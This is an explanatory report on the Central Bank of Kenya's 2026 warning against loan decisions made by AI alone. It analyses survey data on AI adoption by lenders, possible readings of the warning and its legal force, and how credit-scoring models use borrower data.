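# The Central Bank of Kenya's 2026 warning against loan decisions made by AI alone

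## Who lends money in Kenya, and how much do lenders rely on AI?

In September 2026 the Central Bank of Kenya warned banks against using artificial intelligence (AI) to approve or reject loans. Most Kenyan banks had already built AI into the core of their operations, according to *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans*, Ngugi's report on the warning in the newspaper *The Standard*.

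The Central Bank of Kenya runs monetary policy and supervises banks. It also licenses companies that keep records of who repays loans, smaller deposit-takers, and a fast-growing group of firms that lend through phones. AI in lending is mostly machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns linked to repayment or default in the records of past borrowers and applies them to new applicants. The number of Kenyans the warning affects depends on which companies make the loans and how much of each decision they leave to a program.

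### The lenders

Commercial banks provide most of the credit in Kenya. Thirty-eight of them, and one mortgage finance company, answered the Central Bank of Kenya's *Commercial Bank’s Credit Officer Survey* for the quarter that ended in June 2026. The sector's gross loans then stood at KSh 4,645.5 billion, a little over half of its total assets of KSh 8,877.4 billion. Of those loans, 14.8 percent, or nearly KSh 690 billion, were non-performing, which means that repayments were seriously overdue, usually by 90 days or more. The ratio had been 15.6 percent in March, but most of the improvement came from new lending, as total loans grew by 4.3 percent while the stock of bad loans shrank by 1.3 percent. Without that growth in lending, the ratio would have fallen only to about 15.4 percent. Bad loans on this scale give banks a reason to want better predictions of who will repay.

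The central bank also supervises fourteen microfinance banks, according to Sacco Review's *Kenya’s banking sector shows resilience despite tight lending and rising credit risks*. Like commercial banks, they take deposits, but their loans are smaller and go mainly to households and small traders.

A digital credit provider is a non-bank company licensed by the central bank to lend through digital channels, usually a phone app or a text menu. Sacco Review reported that the number of licence holders rose from 52 in mid-2024 to 85 in the first half of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 256, according to Kevin Mutiso's opinion article, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Mutiso chairs the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, a trade body for digital lenders. He put these companies' lending at 8.37 million loans worth more than KSh 150 billion but didn't name the period. The average loan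 is therefore about KSh 18,000.

The KSh 150 billion that digital lenders have lent equals only about 3 percent of the banks' loan book, and even that overstates their share, because it includes loans that borrowers have since repaid. Digital lenders matter more for the number of decisions they make. Each of the 8.37 million loans required a decision, as did every refused application, which that total excludes.

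Much small lending in Kenya runs over mobile money, which lets people pay, receive and store money in an account tied to their phone number, without going to a bank. The best-known service is M-Pesa, run by the telephone company Safaricom. A lender pays the loan into the borrower's mobile-money account and collects repayment from it. The lender can also use the account's history as alternative data, meaning information for scoring other than past loans and collateral. Banks lend by phone as well. In the Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Sector Innovation Survey 2025*, 96 percent of banks and microfinance banks had a mobile banking service at the end of 2025, and credit was commonly offered through these services. Although a phone loan may come from either a bank or a digital credit provider, the central bank addressed its warning to banks and not to digital credit providers.

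Kenya's three credit reference bureaus, TransUnion, Creditinfo and Metropol, collect repayment records and sell reports and scores to lenders, but do not lend themselves. Participants at an industry forum said about 26 million Kenyans have a profile with the bureaus, according to People Daily's *Financial institutions urged to embrace AI and credit scoring to expand access*. Savings and credit cooperatives (SACCOs) also lend to their members, but the central bank did not include them in its technology surveys, so the adoption figures do not cover them.

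### Scores, decisions and reviews

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Lenders used scores long before machine learning, and a score can come from a short table of points or from a model too complex for anyone to follow. Lenders decide separately how to use the score.

A shopkeeper might apply for KSh 20,000 and get a low score. If the lender's software compares the score with a threshold and sends a refusal within seconds, without an employee looking at the case, the decision is solely automated, which means that a machine made it with no meaningful human involvement. The decision is still solely automated if an employee presses a key to confirm whatever the software recommends, because the employee hasn't exercised any judgment.

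At another lender, a loan officer reads the same score alongside the shopkeeper's sales records, asks a question or two, and decides. Using a model to inform a person's decision in this way is called decision support. In human review, a person with the authority and information to change the outcome examines the case. This can take place before the lender sends a refusal or after the shopkeeper complains. A call-centre employee who can only read the refusal aloud does not provide human review.

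A lender can automate loan decisions without AI, for example with a program that rejects anyone who has an unpaid loan on file. If a credit committee reads a machine-learning forecast before it votes, the lender uses AI but people still make the decision. The number of lenders that use AI is therefore an indirect measure of how many loan decisions are automated, but it is the only count available.

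### The central bank's survey of AI

That count comes from the Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector*. The central bank sent out the questionnaire in March 2025, asking about the position on 31 December 2024, and published the results on 3 July 2025. In its notice, the bank said it aimed to measure AI adoption and identify trends and risks to inform policy. The 125 respondents were 37 commercial banks, one mortgage finance institution, 14 microfinance banks, three credit reference bureaus and 70 digital credit providers.

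Half of the institutions had adopted AI, including 66 percent of commercial banks, 57 percent of microfinance banks and 43 percent of digital credit providers. None of the credit bureaus had adopted it, though one was experimenting with it.

Among institutions that had adopted AI, the most common use was credit risk assessment (65 percent), followed by cybersecurity (54 percent), customer service (43 percent), electronic identity checks (41 percent) and fraud control (40 percent). The summary of the Central Bank of Kenya's report gives these as shares of "respondents", while the body gives them as shares of the institutions that had adopted AI. The body must be correct, because 65 percent of all 125 respondents would be 81 institutions, and only about 63 used AI at all. Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* correctly gives the figure as 65 percent of the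 lenders already using AI.

Press accounts of the split by type of lender are easier to misread. TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* put the share that relies on AI for credit scoring at 80 percent of digital credit providers, 75 percent of microfinance banks and 45 percent of commercial banks. Taken as shares of all lenders the numbers cannot hold, because 80 percent of the 70 digital credit providers is 56, and only 30 of them used AI. Taken as shares of AI users they fit. They give 24 digital credit providers, six microfinance banks and eleven commercial banks, 41 institutions together, and 41 is 65 percent of 63. (Eleven of 25 banks is strictly 44 percent, a point below the published figure.)

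The table converts the percentages back to numbers of institutions. It includes the mortgage finance institution among the commercial banks, as the central bank's breakdown does.

| Type of institution | Surveyed | Using AI | Using AI on credit risk | Share of all surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 38 | 25 | 11 | 29% |
| Microfinance banks | 14 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| Digital credit providers | 70 | 30 | 24 | 34% |
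| Credit reference bureaus | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 125 | 63 | 41 | 33% |

About one in three institutions was using AI to assess credit risk at the end of 2024. Without the bureaus, which do not lend, the figure rises only to 34 percent.

Counting all lenders, rather than only those that use AI, also narrows the gap between digital credit providers and commercial banks, from 80 percent against 45 to 34 percent against 29. A digital credit provider has little besides lending to use AI on, whereas a bank can start with its help desk or network security. Microfinance banks have the highest share, at 43 percent, but that is six of fourteen institutions, so one bank more or fewer would change the share by seven points.

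The 33 percent is a share of companies. A bank with millions of customers and an app with a few thousand each count once, so that third of lenders could account for a small part of the country's loans or most of them. The figure is also old, and at least 186 of the 256 digital credit providers licensed in September 2026 were not among the 70 that answered.

Respondents may also have meant different things by AI. The central bank's glossary defines it broadly, as the simulation of human intelligence in machines. All three credit bureaus reported no AI, although they sell credit scores. They presumably compute those scores with older statistical formulas, and a lender with a similar formula could have reported using AI. The digital lenders' answers raise the same doubt. Mutiso writes in allAfrica that models decide all 8.37 million digital loans, yet 40 of the 70 digital credit providers told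 the central bank that they had not adopted AI. Both could be true if many of these lenders decide by fixed rules, or if adoption has risen sharply since 2024.

### How far the users had got

The central bank also asked every respondent to place itself on a five-step scale of AI maturity from Gartner, an American research and consulting firm. At Level 1, an organisation is exploring AI. At Level 2, it runs pilots and starts to set money aside for AI. At Level 3, it uses AI in at least one business process and has some rules for managing it. At Level 4, it uses AI in most processes, and at Level 5, it builds new products and business models on AI.

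Of the 125 institutions that responded, including bureaus, 54 percent put themselves at Level 1, 13 percent at Level 2, 19 percent at Level 3, 4 percent at Level 4 and 1 percent at Level 5. The remaining 9 percent had not considered using AI.

These self-ratings are hard to reconcile with the adoption figures. Only about 31 institutions placed themselves at Level 3 or higher, where AI runs in at least one process, but 63 said they had adopted AI and 41 said they used it for credit risk. At least ten of the 41 must therefore have rated themselves as still exploring or piloting AI. Most of the mismatch comes from digital credit providers, of which 24 reported using AI for credit risk but only about 15 claimed Level 3 or higher. Some respondents probably reported a trial as use, and others may have rated themselves lower because the rest of the company lagged behind the credit department. Either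 way, 41 looks more like an upper estimate of the institutions that routinely scored borrowers with AI at the end of 2024.

The central bank asked institutions that use AI about explainability, which is how far a model's output can be traced to reasons that the affected person can understand. Of these institutions, 56 percent had taken measures to make their models explainable. The share was 75 percent among microfinance banks, 56 percent among commercial banks and 50 percent among digital credit providers. Even these measures don't guarantee that a refused customer would understand the reason, and the 44 percent without them are a serious gap in lending, though not a majority. Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows* described most banks as unable to explain fully how their models make decisions. It also combined the two lowest levels of the maturity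 scale into a figure of 67 percent, but that scale does not measure explainability.

Many AI users also lacked other safeguards. Forty-one percent had a policy on AI, and 62 percent had taken steps against bias in their models. Forty percent had outsourced the development of their AI applications, and outside companies supplied services including credit scoring. A lender that outsources credit scoring may need the supplier to explain why a model lowered an applicant's score.

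Among institutions that already used AI, the most common obstacles were a shortage of skills and high costs, each cited by 46 percent, followed by governance and regulatory compliance at 43 percent. (The microfinance banks' percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, which matches the eight microfinance banks that had AI.) Compliance worried 52 percent of the commercial banks in this group, compared with 37 percent of the digital credit providers. Institutions without AI gave cost and lack of skills as their main reasons for not using it.

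Of the 125 respondents, 93 percent wanted the central bank to issue guidance on AI, including at least 91 percent of each type of institution. They asked for clarity on data governance, fairness and the use of other companies' models, for frameworks to manage risk, and for rules on reporting failures. The central bank said in the same report that it had begun work on guidance. Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI* reported that by November 2025 the bank was preparing a guidance note, a document in which a regulator states what it expects of the firms it supervises.

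The demand makes sense given the respondents' plans. Eighty-three percent of all institutions, about 104, thought they were likely to use AI for credit risk assessment in future. Among commercial banks, 92 percent thought so, while only 29 percent were using it for this purpose at the time.

### Have most banks embedded AI in their core operations?

Judging by the survey, Ngugi's sentence about a majority of banks is right about how many have adopted AI but overstates how deeply they use it. Two thirds of commercial banks had adopted AI by the end of 2024, but only about 13 of the 38 rated themselves at a level where AI runs in at least one process, and one placed itself above Level 3. Eleven used AI for credit risk. In the foreword, the Central Bank of Kenya wrote of "early adopters" embedding AI in core functions, a smaller group than a majority of banks.

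*Nation*'s *Banks shed 6pc of clerical workers amid shift to AI*, by contrast, understated banks' use of AI by reporting that half of them used it. That figure covers all respondents, including many digital credit providers, which pull it down. *Nation* also credited AI with a 5.5 percent fall in banks' clerical staff, to 12,169, in 2024, when total bank employment grew by 2.4 percent. The staff numbers alone don't show how much of the fall came from AI and how much from customers moving to phone banking.

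Adoption has very likely risen since December 2024, so Ngugi's description may fit September 2026 better than it fitted the survey date. The newer official publications do not show whether it does. *CBK Report Shows Kenyan Banks Are Quietly Turning Into Fintechs* (Sama, 2026) summarises the central bank's Bank Supervision Annual Report for 2025, whose AI figure comes from the same March 2025 survey. Much of the report's other material on technology comes from the innovation survey. In February 2026, the central bank asked 52 institutions (37 commercial banks, 14 microfinance banks and one mortgage finance institution) about their position at the end of 2025. The innovation survey did not include digital credit providers.

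In the innovation survey, 83 percent of the institutions had adopted application programming interfaces, which let one company's software exchange data with another's. Fewer had adopted big data and data analytics (42 percent), cloud computing (38 percent) or biometrics (37 percent). Banks can use these technologies to automate lending, since a model needs a steady supply of outside data, but adopting them does not mean that banks have automated it.

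Asked which part of their operations was least digitised, 35 percent of the institutions, about 18 of the 52, named credit. The Central Bank of Kenya reported that lending to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises lagged most, and listed the steps involved as application, appraisal, approval, disbursement, repayment and collection. The summary of the same document attaches this list to the 15 percent of institutions that named account opening. That looks like an editing mistake, because Sama also found that over a third of banks in the annual report named lending.

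Credit is both the most common use of AI and the area that banks most often call least digitised, partly because the two findings cover different institutions. The 65 percent covers only institutions that already had AI, and more than a third of those were digital credit providers, which did not answer the innovation survey. A single bank can also score small phone loans with a model while processing a trader's application for a secured loan on paper. Paper processing may not last, since 79 percent of microfinance banks and 66 percent of commercial banks in the innovation survey counted credit, deposit and capital-raising services among the most important areas for innovation in the short to medium term.

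Press reports from 2026 suggest that lenders are using AI more, but give no figures for its use. In August, Nabiswa's *Kenya lenders turn to AI, digital assets to reshape credit market* reported that the financial sector was increasingly using AI and alternative data to assess credit. In July, Ngugi's *Banks explore AI-powered early warning system to curb bad loans* reported that Kenyan commercial banks were in talks with IronOne Technologies, an American firm, about a system to predict defaults up to six months ahead. The report's summary names no bank. The AI survey's annex lists every respondent, from Equity Bank and KCB to the phone lender Tala, but the central bank published their answers only as totals, so they don't show which lenders use AI.

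The central bank also uses AI. Its research department uses it for short-term economic forecasting, and the bank is looking at more than 300 other applications, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In November 2026 the bank's director of research, Robert Mudida, said it was considering AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, for areas such as payments. He said the bank would keep human oversight of decisions made with them.

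### The missing count of decisions

None of these publications gives the number of loans that a machine approved or refused without a person. The 65 percent figure can't be used as an estimate because it covers all "credit risk assessment", which may mean using a model to decide on new applications, set the size of a loan, or monitor existing loans. The IronOne system, for example, would warn a bank that an existing borrower is likely to have trouble repaying. A bank that bought it could truthfully report using AI on credit risk even if its loan officers still decided every application themselves.

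In the survey, institutions described manual handling of exceptions, powers to override the model, checks on samples of its output, manual review of high-stakes decisions, and appeals to a person against AI decisions. The central bank did not say how many institutions followed each practice. The closest figure is the 70 percent of institutions that named "access to training and human oversight" among the mechanisms supporting their AI strategy. That answer combines staff training with oversight, so an institution could have chosen it even if it offered only training. It also doesn't show whether the overseer sees each application, a sample, or a monthly report.

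The practices affect borrowers very differently. Sampling can reveal after some weeks that a model refuses too many people, but it doesn't help applicants outside the sample. An appeal helps only those who know about it and ask for one. The model serves as decision support only if an officer examines the case before the applicant gets an answer. The central bank's percentages do not show how many of the 41 institutions, if any, worked this way.

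The limited indirect evidence suggests that practice varies by the kind of loan. Banks call lending their least digitised activity, especially lending to small businesses, so employees must still be doing much of the appraisal there. Digital loans number in the millions and average KSh 18,000, so a lender probably could not afford to pay an officer to study each application. Solely automated decisions are therefore probably most common in small phone loans, including those made by banks, and much rarer in the larger loans that make up most of banks' lending. To test this inference, the central bank would have to ask lenders of every type how many applications they decided without review by an employee, and how often employees who reviewed applications changed the result.

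## What did the central bank warn about, and is the warning binding?

The warning from the Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) became public through Ngugi's article *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*, which *The Standard* had published by 12 September 2026. A day later the article was online under a new headline, "CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans". Neither headline names an official, a document or a date. No speech, circular or press release from the CBK containing the warning has surfaced, so its exact terms remain uncertain.

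One possible source is the central bank's Bank Supervision Annual Report for 2025, which came out at about the same time. Sama reported its release on 22 September, ten days after Ngugi's article was online, so the dates fit poorly. Ngugi may have seen an early copy, or Sama may have covered the report late, but nothing so far connects the report with the warning.

### Four possible meanings

The two headlines imply different rules. A requirement to seek approval would let banks use AI once somebody has agreed. A warning against using AI to decide on loans is closer to a ban, and its scope depends on what counts as using AI to decide. The table sets out four rules the central bank could have had in mind and how each would apply to three ways of handling a loan application.

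| Possible rule | Software approves by itself | Software refuses by itself | Loan officer decides after reading an AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in credit decisions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No decision by AI alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No refusal without human review | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Approval before AI is used | Allowed once approved | Allowed once approved | Unclear |

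Read literally, the later headline could mean a complete ban on AI in credit decisions, but this is unlikely. A ban would stop loan officers from consulting a machine-learning score, and the eleven commercial banks that told the central bank they used AI on credit risk would have to withdraw their models from lending decisions. It would also contradict the governor, who had spoken in favour of AI in lending two months earlier, and the first headline, which implies that approval is available.

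Both headlines mention rejecting and approving loans, so they don't support reading the warning as a rule about refusals only. A consumer protection agency might naturally limit a rule to refusals, since refused applicants are the people most likely to want a second look. A bank supervisor has at least as much reason to worry about wrong approvals, which can add to a bank's non-performing loans, as about wrong refusals, which lose it a customer.

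A rule against decisions by AI alone best fits what the central bank's officials have said elsewhere, but this reading is an inference. Neither headline contains "alone", "solely" or "without human review".

The rule on prior approval is the hardest to interpret because it is unclear from the headline who approves. It could be the central bank, which would examine a model before a bank uses it, or the bank's own board or risk committee. Or an employee could have to approve each loan that the model recommends, in which case the rule would amount to a ban on decisions by AI alone.

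The difference matters a great deal for small loans. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications for phone loans in a day. If the central bank approves models, the bank needs one approval and can then let the software decide every application. If an employee must approve each decision and spends five minutes on it, the bank needs about 830 hours of work a day, or more than 100 full-time staff. The headline could therefore describe either a filing requirement or a rule that would end instant lending by banks.

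The word "banks" is also ambiguous. Kenya's microfinance banks take deposits and lend under a separate statute, the Microfinance Act, and the headlines don't show whether the warning covers them. Digital credit providers are not banks, and neither headline mentions them.

### What officials said before the warning

The central bank had already begun work on AI guidance when it published its survey in July 2025. Matu Mugo, its director of bank supervision, gave more detail at the launch of an AI hackathon in Nairobi on 20 November 2025. He said the central bank wanted to "maximise the benefits of technology while minimising the risks", according to Business Today's *CBK Sets New Tone for Responsible AI as Financial Sector Embraces Automation*. The planned guidance note would cover risks, safeguards and good practice. Mugo intended it to make innovation safer without slowing it down.

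Mugo also said that human oversight would remain essential, especially where algorithmic decisions affect people's livelihoods. A refused business loan can do that. But "oversight" is loose enough that a monthly check on a sample of decisions could satisfy it.

The governor, Kamau Thugge, addressed lending directly when he opened the East African Banking School conference in Diani in July 2026. Muriuki (2026), in *Banks urged to move beyond collateral as AI reshapes lending*, reported that Thugge saw potential for AI to improve lending decisions. He wanted models to be "transparent, explainable, and subject to effective human oversight", and said responsibility for credit decisions "must continue to rest with banks and not algorithms".

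In Thugge's view, a bank cannot blame its loan decisions on an algorithm or the company that supplied it. This matters in Kenya, where many institutions outsource their AI. It does not mean that people must make the decisions, because a bank can accept full responsibility for a decision that no employee made, just as it answers for a cash machine that pays out the wrong amount. Thugge's call for effective oversight comes closer to requiring a person in the decision, but he did not ask for a review of every application, at least in the remarks that Muriuki reported.

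The September warning goes further than these speeches. Mugo and Thugge described how banks should manage their models. The warning is that banks should not use AI to accept or reject loan applications, or should not do so without approval. If *The Standard*'s wording is accurate, the central bank moved in ten months from a general principle of oversight to a restriction on a particular use. But a headline writer may have shortened another call for human oversight into something that sounds stricter. The headline changed within a day, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

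### The central bank's own use of AI

Officials raised human oversight again in the autumn, this time for the central bank's own work. Research director Robert Mudida promised that humans would oversee any AI agents, which he described as software trained to take over critical decisions from people, according to allAfrica's *CBK Explores Use of Ai Agents in Banking Operations* (2026). He saw "great opportunities but also great dangers" in them, so the bank was "going slowly". It was also testing a chatbot.

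The roughly 300 applications under study span 14 departments, and the bank had begun to implement only some of them by October, according to allAfrica's *Thugge Says Ai to Strengthen CBK's Economic Analysis* (2026). The two articles describe mainly economic uses. The research department estimates the current state of the economy before official statistics come out, a technique called nowcasting, and passes the results to the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the central bank's interest rate. The bank also proposes to use machine learning to improve its inflation forecasts and new kinds of data to get more timely information about economic activity. Thugge said the technology would help staff analyse trends and make policy decisions.

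This is decision support in the strict sense, because a committee receives a forecast along with other evidence and then votes. It has weeks between meetings and makes one decision at a time, so the central bank's practice offers little help to a lender that issues thousands of small loans a day. The central bank is also considering an agent to handle payments, which would be a closer comparison because it would act quickly on many individual cases. The central bank hasn't yet explained how its staff would oversee such an agent.

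Neither Mudida nor Thugge discussed commercial lending in these reports, and neither repeated, softened or withdrew the September warning.

### The guidance note

The guidance note that Mugo promised is the most likely place for the central bank to set out its full rule on loan decisions. Business Today described the bank as "finalising" the note in November 2025, but the same article quoted Mugo using the word "formulating", which suggests an earlier stage.

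The central bank does not seem to have published the note. In July 2026 it was missing from *Legislation and Guidelines*, the page where the central bank publishes its rules. The page lists guidance notes on subjects such as cybersecurity, climate risk and customer checks. It also lists drafts, including regulations for companies that deal in virtual assets and a consumer protection framework, so a draft on AI released for public comment would probably have appeared there too. No announcement of the note has surfaced since. The central bank could have sent a draft to banks privately, which would explain how a newspaper came to report a warning with no public document behind it, but there is no evidence that this happened.

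The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner published its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July 2026, ahead of the central bank's planned note. The two are separate, and the Commissioner's note is based on data protection law.

### Is a bank obliged to follow the warning?

A warning in a speech or a newspaper does not create a legal duty, so a bank that ignored it would break no rule unless its conduct already violated an existing one. The central bank has stronger instruments, which differ in how it makes them and in what it can do to a bank that disregards them.

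A regulation is the strongest kind of rule below an Act of Parliament, and it has the force of law. Making one takes time and involves people outside the central bank. When the government wanted to change the fines that banks face, for example, the Treasury announced the regulations and a parliamentary committee on delegated legislation reviewed them. A regulation on AI lending would presumably follow the same process.

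Guidelines are quicker to issue. Section 33(4) of the Banking Act lets the central bank issue them directly to banks, and it cites that section as the basis for its guideline on money laundering. Its 2013 prudential guidelines are a large set of standing requirements for how a bank manages its business, and it published risk management guidelines the same year. The central bank says that regulations and guidelines both subject banks to requirements and restrictions, so a bank can't treat a guideline as mere advice.

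The legal status of guidance notes is less clear than that of the prudential guidelines, and the central bank lists the two separately. How binding a note is depends on its wording and on the legal power used to issue it. If the central bank issues its AI note under section 33(4), it can claim the same legal basis as for a guideline. But whichever section it uses, the central bank would struggle to enforce a sentence saying that banks "should consider" having an employee review refusals. It could much more easily enforce one saying that they "shall not" refuse an applicant without such a review.

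An earlier note suggests how the central bank might follow up. It issued guidance on cybersecurity to banks in 2017 and was still measuring how far they had followed it eight years later. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on the Adoption of the 2017 CBK Guidance on Cybersecurity*, published in June 2025, covers the security technologies that banks had adopted and how mature their defences were. A bank that was slow to adopt an AI note might likewise be surveyed before the central bank took any other step.

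Even an informal warning carries some weight because the central bank licenses banks, inspects them and can question their managers about anything that affects their soundness. Kenyan banks have moved to risk-based pricing, under which the interest rate depends on how risky the borrower is. *CBK signals on-site inspection of banks' credit pricing model from March 2027* (Mbogoh, 2026) reports that the central bank intends to examine their pricing models on the premises from that date. To check whether a bank charges riskier borrowers the right premium, inspectors have to look at how it estimates risk, and many banks will use the same estimate when deciding whether to lend. Inspectors could therefore see how banks use models in credit decisions, with or without a guidance note on AI.

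The warning is not law, but it puts pressure on banks, most of which would rather not argue with an inspector over a practice that the central bank has publicly warned against. A cautious compliance department will probably treat the warning as a sign of what the guidance note will contain, and keep an employee involved in loan decisions for now. The pressure works best on banks with little reason to resist, and less well on a bank whose phone loans are profitable because no employee handles them.

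Parliament could bind all lenders by law, but it has not done so. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide written by lawyers, describes Kenya as having no dedicated AI legislation in force. A pending AI Bill would require human oversight of critical decisions and oblige companies to tell affected people how far a decision is automated and what the company has done about bias. If the bill passes in that form and loan decisions count as critical, lenders would have a statutory duty to keep human oversight of those decisions, whereas the central bank has so far issued a warning.

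### Penalties

The central bank can fine banks, and the government has been increasing the amounts. The Banking (Penalties) Regulations, 2025, went before the parliamentary committee in November 2025. According to Radio Generation's *Treasury proposes rules to tighten oversight and safeguard depositors*, the Treasury said the regulations would allow stiffer penalties for violations of the Banking Act "and related guidelines". Individuals can be fined as well as institutions, so a manager who approves a forbidden practice may also be at risk.

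By July 2026 the central bank had posted the penalties regulations on its website without the "draft" label it gave several others. This suggests that the regulations had become final, but it does not prove that they had taken effect.

The phrase about related guidelines means the central bank would not need a regulation on AI before it could punish a bank over AI lending. A guideline would be enough, and a guidance note under section 33(4) might be, although a bank could contest whether a note is a "guideline" for this purpose. A newspaper report of a warning is neither a guideline nor a guidance note, so to fine a bank today for letting a model refuse applicants, the central bank would have to show that the practice broke an existing requirement, such as one on risk management. The risk management requirements date from 2013, when machine learning was rare in Kenyan lending, and a general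 duty to manage credit risk doesn't obviously forbid automated decisions. A bank with well-tested models and low losses could argue that it was managing the risk better than its loan officers had.

According to the law firm ENSafrica, a draft of the penalties regulations requires the central bank to notify a bank or person in writing of a suspected violation and consider their response before reaching a decision. They can then seek a review or appeal to the High Court. Under the older regulations, they had no right to reply or appeal. ENSafrica expected the larger number of offences and the higher fines to deter misconduct, mainly money laundering. For AI lending, the right of appeal may matter as much as the size of the fine, because it would let a court decide whether a loosely worded note on AI is enforceable.

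### Digital credit providers

None of this automatically applies to digital credit providers, the companies that make most of their loans by phone app. A guideline under section 33(4) of the Banking Act applies to institutions licensed under that Act, and they would face the fines for breaching it. Digital credit providers operate under the Central Bank of Kenya Act and regulations from 2022, so the central bank would have to use its powers under that Act to bind them.

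It has begun to widen those powers. According to a comparison by the technology publication CIO Africa, the 2022 regulations cover only companies that lend digitally, while a 2025 draft covers every company that lends without taking deposits, whether on paper or by phone. The draft relies on powers that Parliament added in 2024. It would require a registered office in Kenya and stricter vetting of the people in charge, whom the central bank would have to approve before their appointment. Requiring approval before a lender deploys a lending model would fit with these changes, though CIO Africa's comparison doesn't mention such a rule. The new regulations were still in draft in July 2026.

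The central bank can also issue a single document for different kinds of firms if the law behind it covers them all. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership* (2025), on identifying the people who really own or control a customer, applies to commercial banks, mortgage finance companies, microfinance banks, non-bank lenders, money transfer and payment firms, and currency exchange bureaus. It covers them all because the central bank issued it under the law against money laundering rather than the Banking Act. Kenya has no equivalent statute on AI. To cover digital credit providers, an AI guidance note would have to cite the Central Bank of Kenya Act as well as the Banking Act, or the central bank would have to issue a second note alongside it.

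A draft consumer protection framework comes closest to a common rule for loan decisions. The Central Bank of Kenya and other financial regulators invited comments on it until 28 April 2026. It covers the whole financial sector and rests on six principles, including fair treatment, transparency, data privacy and accessible complaint handling. According to TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans*, a lender would have to make a reasonable assessment that the customer can repay without hardship, based on reliable information about income, expenses and existing debts. TechCabal noted that lenders currently raise a customer's limit based on past repayments, without fully checking whether the customer can carry more debt.

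TechCabal concluded that the draft would limit models that rely mainly on behavioural data or predictive scoring, because it would change the information that a decision must rest on. As TechCabal describes it, the draft would not require a person to make the decision, and a program with access to a borrower's income and debts could carry out the assessment by itself. The draft would therefore bind digital lenders more tightly than the September warning does, but on the information they use rather than on who makes the decision.

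Until one of these drafts becomes final, the warning affects lenders unevenly. A trader who wants to borrow KSh 18,000 by phone could apply to a bank or a digital credit provider. Both might use similar software, but only the bank has a warning to consider, at least from this source. If banks responded by adding a manual check, digital lenders would have the faster product and some borrowers would switch to them.

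### How lenders responded

Neither the Kenya Bankers Association, the banks' trade body, nor any individual bank appears to have replied publicly to the warning. Earlier in the year, at the July conference in Diani, the association's chairman, Paul Russo, urged banks to use AI and alternative data to understand risk better and to make more people and businesses "bankable". Muriuki reported that Russo thought collateral would always have a place in lending but should not be the main basis for it.

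Kuria Kimani, who chairs the National Assembly's finance committee, pressed the same point harder. He told the bankers that they would "have no one to lend to" if they kept relying on collateral, because young entrepreneurs have none, and that they had to improve their data analytics. Gideon Kipyakwai, the head of the credit bureau Metropol, said AI was making credit decisions faster and more accurate. Delegates agreed that the systems had to be transparent and explainable.

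Within a few months, banks have heard calls from lawmakers and their own association to lend to people without collateral, which is hard to do cheaply without models, and a warning from the central bank about letting those models decide. The association also expected banks to lend more than KSh 400 billion to small and medium-sized businesses by the end of 2026, according to Mbogoh. The calls and the warning are compatible if banks use AI for decision support and can afford the loan officers, but they may not be for the smallest loans.

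The closest thing to a response came from the digital lenders, whom the warning did not address. On 14 September, two days after Ngugi's article was online, Kevin Mutiso of their trade association published an opinion article, allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026). He may have written it before the warning became public, and its opening does not mention the warning. Mutiso was about to moderate a panel on AI in credit scoring at a convention in Naivasha, with banks, savings cooperatives, digital lenders, a rating agency and a credit bureau present. The full headline ends with a call to decide who governs the technology, and he wanted the discussion to start from the fact that models already make the decisions. That fact makes any rule against decisions by AI alone awkward to apply to digital credit providers, because they would have to rebuild a business that already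 runs without loan officers.

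## How does a model turn a borrower's data into a decision?

A lending model estimates each applicant's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will not repay as agreed. The lender then applies its own rules to that number to approve or refuse the loan and to set a loan limit and a price.

Kenyan lenders publish little about either step. The most detailed account is *Risk, Data, Alignment* by Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), based on nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi in 2025. They interviewed 30 people and followed four startups that build scoring tools for banks, savings cooperatives and digital lenders. They withheld the names of the startups and interviewees, so the study describes how the work is typically done but not which lender does what.

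### The data

To train a model, a lender matches what it knew about each past borrower on the day of the application with how the loan turned out. It has to wait for the outcomes, perhaps a month or two for a short phone loan and years for a car loan.

A lender also knows repayment outcomes only for the people it lent to. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, illustrate the effect with simulated data. In their simulation, 8.7 percent of all applicants would default, compared with 3.3 percent of those an earlier approval policy had accepted. A lender that trains a model only on accepted borrowers has little evidence about the kind of people it used to refuse.

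A new lender has no past loans. Kenyan banks often began with expert scorecards, in which experienced credit officers and risk analysts used their judgment to assign points to borrower characteristics. A consultant who had worked on early scoring at a large bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that this was guesswork, though by experts. Lenders could replace the guesses with statistics once they had repayment data.

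Lenders get a borrower's data mainly from credit reference bureaus, mobile-money accounts and their own records. Several commercial banks and new digital lenders rely heavily on bureau scores for first-time customers, although the bureaus' records have large gaps. According to an unpublished report for the World Bank, cited by Mwesigwa and colleagues, only 40 percent of micro, small and medium-sized businesses had bureau records.

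Safaricom holds the full M-Pesa history, and other lenders rebuild part of it from text messages. M-Pesa sends the customer an alert after every transaction, so an app with permission to read messages can add up income, bills, airtime and bets. Many interviewees considered this the best source available. A bank product manager said that banks also collect data this way, with help from technology firms, but that the rebuilt statements are not fully accurate.

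For existing customers, a lender can also use its own records of balances, past loans and how promptly the customer repaid them. Lenders therefore usually keep an application model for new borrowers and a behavioural model for existing ones.

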